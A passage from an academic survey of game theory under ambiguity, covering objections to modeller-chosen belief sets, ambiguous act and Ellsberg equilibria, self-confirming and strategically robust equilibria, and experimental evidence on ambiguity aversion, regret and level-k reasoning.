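| Bayes–Nash | −0.183* | −0.628* | +0.013 |
| Minimax regret | −0.146* | −0.039 | +0.033 |
| Restricted minimax regret | −0.155* | −0.059* | +0.005 |

The advantage over Bayesian training is unsurprising, because the restricted method is designed to minimize this score. Its failure to beat maximin even on this score is more informative. Restricting the distributions seems to have mattered more than the choice between regret and payoff. In a run that Aggarwal and How describe in detail, the unrestricted version trained mostly on the left flag, the location allowed least often in the test. Red's strategy stayed fixed during training, so the experiment compares ways of replying to a given opponent and does not test the equilibria themselves.

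## What determines the set of beliefs

In the capture-the-flag experiment, the restriction on beliefs seemed to matter more than the choice between regret and payoff. Most of the concepts discussed so far depend heavily on a belief set that the modeller chooses, which exposes them to a general objection.

### The anything-goes objection

The objection has four premises:

1. What a player chooses under maximin or minimax regret depends on her belief set.
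2. An analyst sees what players do but not what they consider possible, and the definitions restrict belief sets only loosely, for example by requiring them to contain the opponents' actual play.
3. For almost any combination of strategies, some permitted belief sets make it an equilibrium.
4. A theory that fits almost any behaviour does not explain the behaviour it fits.

Calling a combination of strategies an equilibrium therefore explains nothing unless the analyst has independent evidence about the belief sets. The same argument applies when players' types are unknown and the modeller chooses the set of priors.

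The third premise is too strong. Bade (2007), in *Ambiguous Act Equilibria*, changes the −100 in Klibanoff's game to 1:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **D** | 0, 4 | 0, 1 |

Player 1 plays U, so under Klibanoff's concept player 2's belief set must contain U. L then guarantees player 2 at most 0, while R guarantees at least 1, so no permitted belief set makes (U, L) an equilibrium. A Bayesian who wrongly expected D would play L. A maximin player can still be too cautious, but he cannot overestimate his payoff because his belief set must contain his opponent's actual strategy.

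The objection holds under a weaker premise, though, because Klibanoff's concept allows many incompatible outcomes in the same game. Bade proves that in two-player games, each strategy in such an equilibrium is an ordinary best reply to some distribution in the player's set of beliefs. Expected-utility players who disagree about what will happen could therefore behave the same way. She concludes that these equilibria differ from Nash equilibria mainly because the players disagree, and less because they dislike ambiguity.

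This disagreement makes the concept hard to test. In the game with the −100, player 1 is certain that she will play U, but player 2 allows for D. If an experimenter observes D, this contradicts player 1's view of the equilibrium but not player 2's. Bade sees no reason why the experimenter should adopt player 1's view.

### Putting the ambiguity into the strategies

One reply is to let players create the ambiguity themselves, so that their beliefs about each other's strategies can be correct. In an example of Bade's, a professor tests her students on topic A if her basil plants grow more than 300 leaves by the last day of classes, and on topic B otherwise. Students who know this rule know her strategy exactly, but they are still uncertain about the topic because they know little about basil.

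Each player i privately observes one component of the state of the world and chooses a mixed strategy for each value of that component. An ambiguous act equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which players choose these plans. Bade also requires that players not use the states as a shared signal to coordinate, and that they agree on which states are possible, though they may disagree on how likely each one is.

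Her main theorem concerns two players who are averse to ambiguity, in the sense that a coin toss between two equally good options is never worse than both. Their preferences must also be transitive, follow expected utility when probabilities are known, and respond to any improvement in a state they consider possible. Under these assumptions, every ambiguous act equilibrium uses exactly the same actions as some Nash equilibrium, and vice versa. The proof has three steps:

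- Each action that player 1 uses must be optimal against player 2's strategy, since otherwise she would replace it in the states where she uses it. Because she is averse to ambiguity, a mixture of all these actions is optimal too.
- No other mixture can do at least as well against every action player 2 uses and better against one of them. If one did, she could gain by shifting some probability to it.
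- A separating-hyperplane argument then gives a distribution over exactly the actions player 2 uses, against which all of player 1's actions are best replies. Repeating this for player 2 gives a Nash equilibrium with the same actions.

An observer who sees the players' actions once therefore cannot tell whether they are averse to ambiguity. This resolves the objection in two-player games, but it also leaves little reason to use the concept.

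The theorem says nothing about how often players use each action. This matters in the closely related Ellsberg games, which Sass (2013), in *Ellsberg Games and the Strategic Use of Ambiguity*, developed with Frank Riedel. There a player asks a trustworthy laboratory to prepare an urn whose composition is only partly known, and lets a draw from it decide her action. Her strategy is a closed, convex set P_i of mixed strategies. Everyone knows the set, but nobody, including her, knows more than that. Her payoff is the lowest expected payoff over all the sets in use:

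U_i(P_1, …, P_n) = min u_i(p_1, …, p_n), with each p_j in P_j.

In an Ellsberg equilibrium, no player gains by switching to another urn. Every Nash equilibrium is an Ellsberg equilibrium, but there can be others. In the coordination game that pays 2 at (U, L) and 1 at (D, R), there is one in which both players use urns that give their first action a probability between 1/3 and 0.9. Player 1's worst case is that L has probability 1/3. Every strategy in her set then has an expected payoff of 2/3, the most she can guarantee. All four outcomes are possible, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium, but (U, L) could occur up to 81 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent in that Nash equilibrium.

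A player never gains by creating ambiguity on her own, because an urn is worth only as much to her as the worst mixed strategy in it. She uses an urn in equilibrium only if she is indifferent between all the mixed strategies in it, so the theory explains why she might accept ambiguity but not why she would want it.

### A superpower that keeps both sides guessing

With three players, ambiguity can produce outcomes that no mixed strategy can. Sass uses a peace negotiation from Joseph Greenberg. Countries A and B each choose war or peace, and war breaks out if either chooses it. A superpower must then punish one of them without knowing which of them started the war. The payoffs go to A, B and the superpower in that order:

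| | Superpower punishes A | Superpower punishes B |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses war** | 0, 9, 1 | 9, 0, 0 |
| **A chooses peace, B chooses war** | 3, 9, 0 | 6, 0, 1 |
| **Both choose peace** | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |

Let p be the probability that the superpower would punish A. If B chooses peace, A gets 9(1 − p) from war and 4 from peace, so A chooses peace only if p is at least 5/9. If A chooses peace, B gets 9p from war, so B chooses peace only if p is at most 4/9. No single p satisfies both conditions. In the only Nash equilibrium, B chooses war, while A and the superpower each choose between their two options with equal probability.

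Now suppose the superpower uses an urn in which p may be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. A fears that p is 0.6 and B fears that it is 0.4, so war is worth 3.6 to each of them. Both choose peace and get 4. The superpower also gets 4 whatever urn it uses, so it has no reason to change. Lo's three-player prisoner's dilemma worked in the same way, except that the modeller assumed the belief sets, whereas here a player's strategy creates them.

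Sass relates the example to Henry Kissinger's account of the talks between Egypt and Israel after the 1973 war, in which both sides feared punishment if negotiations failed. That history fits the model, but it fits equally well if each side had its own pessimistic prior, because peace requires only that A act as if p is at least 5/9 and B as if p is at most 4/9. Bade makes this point about three-player games in general. Her agreement condition lets Bayesians hold different priors, so ambiguous act equilibria can differ from Nash equilibrium even if no player is averse to ambiguity. She thinks games with more than two players need a stronger condition.

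This approach answers the objection best when the ambiguity is public. The analyst can check the contents of an urn that the superpower announces, but if the superpower is only vague, the analyst must again guess what range A and B have in mind.

### Beliefs that experience has not ruled out

Another answer derives belief sets from experience. Suppose members of large populations play the same game repeatedly with strangers, and each learns something after every round, perhaps only her own payoff. Pierpaolo Battigalli in 1987 and, independently, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine in 1993 introduced self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player chooses a best reply to beliefs that her feedback does not contradict. Those beliefs may be wrong about things she never observes.

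Battigalli, Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci extended this concept to ambiguity-averse players in 2015. If a player always uses action a, and the others' true distribution is σ, the distributions she cannot rule out are

Π(a, σ) = {π : π and σ produce the same distribution of feedback for a player who uses a}.

This set always contains the truth, as Klibanoff requires, but it follows from what the player can observe. The 2015 model assigns weights to the distributions in the set and penalizes variation in expected payoff across them, with maximin as the extreme case.

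For example, suppose player 1 can either stay out and get 1, or guess whether player 2 will play L or R and get 3 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. Player 2 wants her to guess wrong, and his choice does not affect his payoff if she stays out. She sees only her own payoff and cannot randomize. If she stays out, she learns nothing about player 2's choices, so either guess could get her 0, and a maximin player continues to stay out. A Bayesian would never stay out, because whatever probability she assigns to L, one of the guesses has an expected payoff of at least 1.5. But if player 1 regularly guesses, she learns from her payoffs how often player 2 plays L. She then faces no ambiguity and chooses as a Bayesian would. Maximin players therefore have all the equilibria that Bayesians have, and some in which player 1 stays out.

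The same reasoning explains why more ambiguity aversion generally enlarges the set of equilibria in this model. A player who observes her payoffs knows the average payoff of her usual action, because every distribution she still considers possible gives that action the same average payoff. Greater aversion can lower the value only of actions she has not tried, so her usual action remains optimal if it was optimal before.

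This reply restricts the analyst more than the first, because an experimenter can control what players observe. But it requires players to have long experience in a stable population, and much of the case against a single prior was based on players who have never met. Aversion to ambiguity also makes the predictions less precise, since it adds equilibria and removes none.

### When every model may be wrong

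Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, drops the assumption that players trust their set of models to contain the truth. They treat each model as an approximation and also consider distributions near it, with a penalty that rises with statistical distance. For a single model π, the value of an action a can take the form

min over ρ of [u(a, ρ) + θD(ρ, π)],

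where D is the distance from π to ρ, and a lower θ means less trust in the model.

Consider the coordination game with the extra payments, where U pays player 1 3 against L and 0 against R, and D always pays her 1. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, player 2 plays L with probability 1/3, and both actions are worth 1 to her. Suppose she has seen all of player 2's past choices and knows this frequency, but still doubts that it describes him correctly. If θ is 1 and D is relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, U is worth

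−ln(2/3 + e^(−3)/3) ≈ 0.38.

D is still worth 1, so she always plays D, and the mixed Nash equilibrium is not self-confirming. In both the classical theory and the 2015 model, by contrast, Nash equilibria are always self-confirming.

The example also shows why Formenti finds that greater uncertainty aversion no longer always enlarges the set of equilibria. The player now distrusts even an action whose payoffs she knows from experience, so more distrust can make her abandon it. The earlier result holds again if players observe their payoffs and fear only errors that are consistent with their feedback.

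Formenti also defines a robust Nash equilibrium, in which every action a player uses is optimal by this cautious standard with the correct distribution as the reference model. In the example, player 1 is indifferent between U and D only if player 2 plays L with probability 0.67. The game is symmetric, so both players use their first action with that probability in the mixed robust equilibrium. As θ falls from very high values to zero, this probability rises from 1/3 to 1. Even with full feedback, the analyst therefore cannot determine the prediction without knowing how much the players distrust what they have learned. Allowing for misspecification is realistic, but it brings back part of the original objection.

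### A fixed distance from equilibrium play

The remaining reply is to set a limit on how far beliefs may stray from actual play. Bade recommends this kind of restriction and credits Marinacci's *Ambiguous games* with providing it through a parameter for the level of ambiguity. ε-contamination also provides it. Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, build the belief set from a measure of distance between strategies.

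The optimal transport distance between two mixed strategies is the least work needed to turn one into the other by moving probability between actions, where the work depends on how far apart the actions are. In a strategically robust equilibrium, each player uses a strategy with the highest guaranteed expected payoff over all distributions within distance ε of what the others actually do. It is therefore one of Klibanoff's equilibria, with those distributions as the belief set. At ε = 0 it is a Nash equilibrium, and when ε is large enough every player uses a maximin strategy.

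If all distinct actions are one unit apart, the distance is the amount of probability moved. Suppose player 2 plays L with probability 1/3 and ε is 0.1. Player 1 then allows for probabilities of L from 0.233 to 0.433, whereas ε-contamination allows only 0.3 to 0.4. If player 2 plays L for certain, the two sets are the same.

The difference matters more when some actions are closer together than others. Suppose a firm expects its rival to charge 0.5, and distance is the difference in price. Under optimal transport with ε = 0.1, the firm allows for a rival that always charges 0.4, or one that charges 0 with probability 0.2 and 0.5 otherwise. Under ε-contamination, it allows for a rival that charges 0 with probability 0.1, but not one that always charges 0.4. Optimal transport can therefore represent small errors that a rival always makes as well as large errors that are rare.

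However, it does not distinguish plausible errors from foolish ones. In Klibanoff's game with the −100, player 1's dominated action is one unit from her other action, as in any two-action game, and player 2 still abandons R for certain once ε exceeds 1/53.

Lanzetti and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists under the standard conditions for a mixed Nash equilibrium, which are either finite action sets or compact action sets with continuous payoffs. If the action sets are also convex and each player's payoff is concave in that player's own action, an equilibrium in pure strategies exists. In finite games, computing an approximate equilibrium is in the complexity class PPAD, so it is no harder than computing an approximate Nash equilibrium, even though each player must guard against infinitely many distributions. One can replace these distributions with an imaginary adversary who changes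 the opponents' actions and incurs a penalty for the distance moved, which turns each player's problem into a linear programme.

In their main example, a self-driving car approaches a father and daughter who want to cross the road. The car can maintain its speed, decelerate or stop, and the family can wait or cross.

| ε | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.03 | (maintain, wait), (stop, cross) and a mixed one |
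| 0.03 to 0.11 | (decelerate, wait), (stop, cross) and a mixed one |
| 0.11 to 0.65 | (decelerate, wait) |
| 0.66 to 1 | (stop, wait) |

Neither Nash equilibrium nor maximin predicts that the car will decelerate while the family waits. If more than about 3 per cent of pedestrians cross unexpectedly, decelerating gives the car a higher average payoff than maintaining its speed.

Caution can also make both players better off. In an inspection game, a worker gets 5 by working. If he shirks, he gets 10 without an inspection and 0 with one. When he works, his employer gets 0 by inspecting and 5 by not inspecting. When he shirks, the employer gets −5 by inspecting and −10 by not inspecting. In the Nash equilibrium, shirking and inspection each have probability 1/2. With doubt ε below 1/2, the worker fears more inspection than occurs and the employer fears more shirking, so both probabilities fall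 to 1/2 − ε. At ε = 0.1, the worker's expected payoff rises from 5 to 5.4 and the employer's from −2.5 to −1.4. Under ε-contamination, the probabilities fall less, to (1/2 − ε)/(1 − ε).

Lanzetti and colleagues call this effect "coordination via robustification" and also find it in a public-good game, a routing problem and Cournot competition. With two firms, doubt has the same effect as a higher production cost. In the earlier Cournot example with a unit cost of 0.2, an ε of 0.05 makes the firms act as if the cost were 0.25. Output and price change by as much as they did under pure pessimism with a doubt of 0.2. The firms earn more, but their customers pay higher prices.

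The effect does not occur in every game. In the game where both players get 9 at (U, L) and 7 at (D, R), doubt makes U too risky. Once ε exceeds 1/8, (D, R) is the only equilibrium, and each player gets 2 less than at (U, L).

The theory is testable if one ε has to hold across many games, because a value estimated in one game may predict badly in another. Requiring a single ε is the most direct answer to the anything-goes objection, although the analyst must also justify the distances between actions. Lanzetti and colleagues do not estimate ε from behaviour, but they support (decelerate, wait) by suggesting that most human drivers would behave this way. An analyst who chose ε between 0.11 and 0.65 for that reason would be inferring the belief set from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

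## Experimental evidence

Belief sets would be less arbitrary if experiments could show how people think about their opponents. Experimenters would have to find out whether people treat an opponent's choice as ambiguous or risky, and whether they respond with maximin, minimax regret or some other rule.

### Why caution is hard to interpret

Suppose a subject can take $18 for certain or choose an action that pays $25 or $14, depending on what a stranger does. If she takes the $18, she may be using maximin. But she may instead think the two outcomes are equally likely and dislike risk, or expect the stranger to choose the action that leaves her with $14. She may also have made a mistake, or care what the stranger gets.

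Two rival theories explain departures from Nash equilibrium without appealing to ambiguity. In level-k theory, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to a level-1 opponent, and so on. In a quantal response equilibrium, players make mistakes, but they make mistakes that reduce their payoff a lot less often than mistakes that reduce it a little, and they expect others to do the same.

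### Do people treat opponents like Ellsberg's urn?

Camerer and Karjalainen (1994), in *Ambiguity-aversion and Non-additive Beliefs in Non-Cooperative Games*, adapted Ellsberg's urns to games. On average, their subjects preferred betting on a device with known probabilities to betting on another subject's choice, and a substantial share of the behaviour did not fit any single probability distribution. The uncertainty came from not knowing the opponents' payoffs, so the results are better evidence of doubts about an opponent's type than of strategic uncertainty in a game both players fully understand.

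In *Ambiguous games*, Pulford and Colman (2007) gave 195 participants a choice between two versions of a game. In the first, the co-player was indifferent between all strategies. In the second, the co-player was one of several types, each with a different dominant strategy. Participants generally preferred the first version, which Pulford and Colman treat as a game of known risk. But an indifferent co-player need not choose every strategy equally often, so participants did not strictly know the probabilities in that version either.

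Half the participants knew that the types were equally likely, which should have removed the ambiguity. This information significantly reduced the aversion among those who expected to wait a week for the outcome. If the aversion came only from not knowing the probabilities, the information should have reduced it just as much among participants who expected to learn the outcome immediately.

Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2006), in *Granny versus Game Theorist*, varied the opponent. At the University of Bonn, 54 subjects played twelve games with three actions per player and learned no results until the end. One group of 18 made two choices in every game, one against a professor of game theory and one against an 84-year-old grandmother, both real people who had already made their choices. On a scale from 0 to 5, the subjects rated their certainty about the professor's behaviour at 3.3 and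 the grandmother's at 1.6. They chose the cautious action more often against the grandmother in all three kinds of game (36 versus 21 per cent, 28 versus 18 per cent and 55 versus 33 per cent), but with only 18 subjects, none of these differences was significant at the 5 per cent level.

The contrast may also depend on seeing both opponents together. Separate groups who faced only the grandmother or only another student rated their certainty at 2.6 and 2.7 and made almost identical choices. The instructions told subjects that the grandmother had had difficulty understanding the experiment. A Bayesian who concluded that she was more likely to make a mistake would also have played more safely against her.

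Eichberger and colleagues also varied the payoffs. In the first game, the safe action pays 25, while the equilibrium action pays 0 against one of the opponent's actions and 100 against the other two. The safe payoff rises to 97 by the fourth game. As the theory predicts, subjects generally chose the safe action more often as its payoff rose, though the change was not significant against the professor. But a risk-neutral Bayesian would behave similarly, preferring the safe action if the probability of getting 0 from the equilibrium action is above 75 per cent in the first game and above only 3 per cent in the fourth. Minimax regret also predicts a change. Under complete uncertainty, a player who cannot randomize chooses the equilibrium action in the first game, because playing safe there could mean forgoing 75, and the safe action in the next three.

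### Games with a safe option

Kelsey and le Roux (2014), in *An Experimental Study on the Effect of Ambiguity in a Coordination Game*, added a safe option R to the battle of the sexes:

| | M | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 300, 100 | 0, 0 | 50, x |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 100, 300 | 55, x |

Kelsey and le Roux studied 80 students in Delhi and Exeter. For x between 100 and 300, the only Nash equilibrium is (B, L), and repeated deletion of dominated strategies gives the same outcome. Yet the share of column players who chose R rose from 73 per cent to 98 per cent as x rose from 120 to 260. They conclude that ambiguity aversion influenced behaviour.

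But the row players split about evenly between T and B. Against that split, L has an expected payoff of 150 and M of 50, so a risk-neutral column player with correct beliefs should choose R whenever x is 170 or more. When x is 120, moderate risk aversion is enough to justify R.

The best evidence of unusual caution comes from the game with x = 60, where 30 per cent of column players still chose R. Playing L with probability 1/4 and M with probability 3/4 would have guaranteed them an expected payoff of 75. But subjects played this game last, and Kelsey and le Roux suggest that some may have got used to choosing R. They also acknowledge that a version of level-k reasoning could explain their results. To rule out risk aversion, they propose telling column players that a computer will choose T and B as often as the human row players did. This would help most at low values of x, since R would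 remain the best reply when x is 170 or more.

le Roux and Kelsey (2015), in *Dragon Slaying with Ambiguity*, compared two games in which caution should have opposite effects. Two players each choose an effort of 100, 110, 120, 130, 140 or 150, at a cost of half the effort. In the weakest-link game, both receive the lower of the two efforts, so 100 is the safe choice. In the best-shot game, both receive the higher effort, so 150 is safe. The 181 subjects combined low effort in the weakest-link game with high effort in the best-shot game 84 times, and did the reverse 42 times. Le Roux and Kelsey interpret the first pattern as ambiguity aversion and the second as ambiguity seeking. They had expected subjects in Exeter to be more cautious against Indian opponents than against local ones, but found no such difference.

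A risk-averse Bayesian could show the more common pattern. If she thinks all six efforts are equally likely, 120 and 130 have the highest expected payoff in the weakest-link game, and slight risk aversion favours 120. In the best-shot game, 100 and 150 both have an expected payoff of 75, but only 150 guarantees it. Le Roux and Kelsey did not measure risk aversion, and every subject played the weakest-link game first.

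### Measuring attitudes separately

Kelsey and le Roux tested whether ambiguity aversion is a stable trait by alternating their coordination games with bets on a three-colour urn. If it were, people who avoid ambiguous urns should also choose safe options in games. When every colour paid 100, 57 of the 80 subjects bet on the colour with the known probability, but 29 of them switched to another colour when its prize fell to 95. These bets had almost no correlation with the choice of R. In *Strategic ambiguity and decision-making*, Kelsey and le Roux (2017) again found that ambiguity mattered more in games than in urn problems and that attitudes depended on the context.

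Calford (2017), in *Uncertainty Aversion in Game Theory*, found more of a connection after measuring attitudes to both risk and ambiguity. In his game, player 1 gets $25 or $14 from action A, $14 or $25 from B, and $18 for certain from C. Player 2 prefers X, against which A pays $25, unless he thinks that player 1 is likely to choose C. If player 1 is neutral towards risk and ambiguity, and player 2 knows this, A is her only rationalizable action. Otherwise all three actions can be rationalizable. Of the 116 subjects who understood the tasks and whom Calford could classify, 35 per cent were averse to ambiguity. The table shows how many chose A:

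| | Ambiguity-neutral | Ambiguity-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk aversion | 74% | 58% |
| High risk aversion | 61% | 41% |

The differences are in the predicted direction, but only the one between 74 and 41 per cent is statistically significant. People who disliked risk were also more likely to dislike ambiguity, so an experimenter who measured only one attitude would exaggerate its effect. The comparison also treats B and C alike, although a subject who expected Y may have chosen B without being averse to ambiguity.

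Calford then showed other subjects how their opponents had chosen in the urn tasks. When subjects saw only the opponent's attitude to ambiguity, 96 per cent played X against a neutral opponent and 67 per cent against an averse one. This suggests that people take an opponent's caution into account. But ambiguity-averse opponents were also more likely to be risk-averse, so subjects may have been responding to risk aversion instead. When subjects saw the opponent's attitudes to both risk and ambiguity, and the opponent had low risk aversion, the opponent's ambiguity aversion made little difference to their choices.

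In *Attitudes to ambiguity in one-shot normal-form games*, Ivanov (2011) inferred subjects' attitudes to ambiguity from their choices in games. He classified 32 per cent of subjects as ambiguity-loving, 46 per cent as neutral and 22 per cent as averse. He used subjects' stated beliefs about their opponents to separate attitudes to ambiguity from attitudes to risk. As Calford points out, Ivanov did not pay subjects for stating their beliefs accurately. A neutral subject who answered carelessly could therefore be classified as ambiguity-loving or averse.

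These studies disagree partly because they could detect different attitudes to ambiguity. Calford's method groups ambiguity-loving subjects with neutral ones, so his figures do not conflict with Ivanov's finding that many people like ambiguity. In games with a safe option, caution is easy to see, but an ambiguity-loving player may look like a neutral player who expects a good outcome.

Attitudes also seem to vary with the game. Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, compared the certain amount of money people would accept instead of playing a game to the value they put on lotteries with the same payoffs. Most people were pessimistic in a game where they gained by matching the other player, and optimistic in one where they gained by doing the opposite. Participants showed no general preference for or against uncertainty that came from another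 person. If this is right, an economist cannot estimate one pessimism parameter from an urn experiment and use it in every game.

### Regret or level-k reasoning?

Minimax regret is hard to distinguish from level-1 reasoning because the two theories make the same prediction in every two-by-two game if regret-minimizing players cannot randomize. Suppose action U pays g more than action D when the opponent plays L, but h less when the opponent plays R. The highest regret is h for U and g for D, so a regret-minimizing player chooses U if g is greater than h. A level-1 player makes the same choice because they think L and R are equally likely. If one action dominates the other, both types of player choose it.

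A regret-minimizing player and a level-1 player can choose differently if the opponent has a third action. Suppose U is better than D by 4 against one action and worse by 3 against each of the other two. The regret-minimizing player chooses U because its maximum regret is 3, compared with 4 for D. The level-1 player treats the three actions as equally likely, so she chooses D because the two losses of 3 from playing U outweigh the gain of 4.

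García-Pola (2020), in *Do people minimize regret in strategic situations?*, found that the two theories agree in surprisingly many of the games used in experiments. He then designed games in which the theories differ, and also analysed data published by Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford in 2006. He found that no one systematically minimized regret in either data set.

This is the most direct evidence against minimax regret as a description of how people play a new game. It counts less against Renou and Schlag's equilibrium with a small ε, which can predict nearly the same play as Nash equilibrium. But for the same reason, that equilibrium gains little support from experiments in which people depart widely from Nash equilibrium.

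Level-k reasoning also does well in the centipede game, where regret and optimism can both explain why players continue. García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík (2019), in *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games*, found that no single model explained all the departures from equilibrium. Level-k reasoning explained some subjects' choices, and quantal response equilibrium explained the choices of others. Models based on different preferences, such as concern for other people, added almost nothing.

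Vravosinos (2023), in *Regret, blame, and division of responsibility in games*, found experimentally that people regret a poor choice less when they can blame the other player for not choosing something better for both. Minimax regret may therefore not measure regret as people feel it in games, because it counts the full loss regardless of who is to blame.

### The traveler's dilemma

Halpern and Pass use the traveler's dilemma as evidence for iterated regret minimization, which predicts a claim of 97 when claims run from 2 to 100 and the bonus is 2. They cite an experiment in which Tilman Becker, Michael Carter and Jörg Naeve invited members of the Game Theory Society to submit strategies. Of the 45 who submitted a single claim, 33 chose 95 or more and only 3 chose the Nash claim of 2. Against all the entries, a claim of 97 earned the highest average payoff, 85.09, while a claim of 2 averaged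 3.92.

Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt tested the effect of the bonus in 2001. Their 50 subjects each made a claim between 180 and 300 cents twice, once with a bonus and penalty of 5 cents and once with a bonus and penalty of 180 cents. The Nash equilibrium claim is 180 cents in both cases.

| | Bonus of 5 | Bonus of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Average claim | 280 | 201 |
| Choice of about 80 per cent of subjects | 300 | 180 |
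| Iterated regret minimization | 291 | 180 |
| Level-1 reasoning | 290 or 291 | 180 |

Subjects responded strongly to the bonus, as regret minimization predicts, but level-1 reasoning makes almost the same prediction. Suppose a level-1 player considers raising her claim from s to s + 1, and the bonus is p. The higher claim earns 1 more against each of the 299 − s claims above s + 1, p − 1 less against a claim of s + 1, and p less against a claim of s. The total change is 300 − s − 2p, which is zero when s is 300 − 2p. Claims of 300 − 2p and 301 − 2p are therefore equally good for her, and iterated regret minimization selects the second. Changing the bonus will not distinguish the two theories while these claims remain well inside the permitted range.

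Neither theory predicts 300, the most common claim. 299 weakly dominates 300, because it earns more against 299 and 300 and the same against every lower claim. A single round of regret minimization allows any claim from 290 to 300, but the second round removes 300. Subjects may have preferred a round number, or wanted both players to do well.

In *Are the Treasures of Game Theory Ambiguous?*, Eichberger and Kelsey explain Goeree and Holt's results by ambiguity, with players again giving extra weight to the best and worst payoffs. Suppose a player expects a claim of 180 but puts an optimistic weight w on the best case. If she claims 299 instead of 180, she gains 119 in the best case and loses the bonus p otherwise. She prefers 299 if w is above p/(119 + p), which is 4 per cent with a bonus of 5 and 60 per cent with a bonus of 180. Ambiguity can thus also explain the effect of the bonus, but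 through optimism rather than the pessimism that maximin assumes.

The regret explanation also does not account well for the effect of experience. In a 1999 experiment, Capra, Goeree and colleagues had subjects play the traveler's dilemma repeatedly, with claims between 80 and 200 cents. In later rounds, average claims were close to 200 when the bonus was 5 or 10 cents, and close to the Nash claim of 80 when it was 50 or 80. Iterated regret minimization predicts a claim of 101 with a bonus of 50, and nothing in the theory would lower this prediction as subjects gain experience. Capra and colleagues explained their results by noisy best replies. When the bonus is small, a traveler loses little by claiming too much, so high claims are common and give others a reason to claim high amounts too.

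### Price data

In price competition, Renou and Schlag's evidence is that their predicted distribution closely matches data Baye and Morgan collected from two laboratory experiments and an internet price-comparison site. Baye and Morgan instead explained the data by small errors that sellers make, using quantal response equilibrium and ε-Nash equilibrium, which tolerates small losses.

Small errors can produce a wide spread of prices. In the market with two firms, no costs and a monopoly price of 1, suppose each firm charges p or more with probability 0.1/p, for p between 0.1 and 1. It then charges exactly 1 with probability 0.1. Each firm's expected profit is 0.095, and it could get at most 0.1 by changing its price. The difference is only half a per cent of the monopoly profit, yet the average price is 0.33. Regret-minimizing firms with a doubt of 10 per cent also charge between 0.1 and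 1, with an average of 0.256. The two distributions have similar shapes, so we cannot tell from a spread of prices whether small errors or regret minimization caused it.

In the internet data, sellers may also differ in reputation, delivery terms or costs, any of which could make their prices differ without regret or error.

Experiments that vary the number of firms are more informative. In a laboratory experiment published in 2000, Martin Dufwenberg and Uri Gneezy found that prices stayed well above the competitive level with two firms, but approached it with three or four once subjects had gained experience. If firms minimize regret, the result favours the version in which they doubt each rival separately. If they doubted all rivals jointly, adding rivals should not have lowered the price buyers paid by much.
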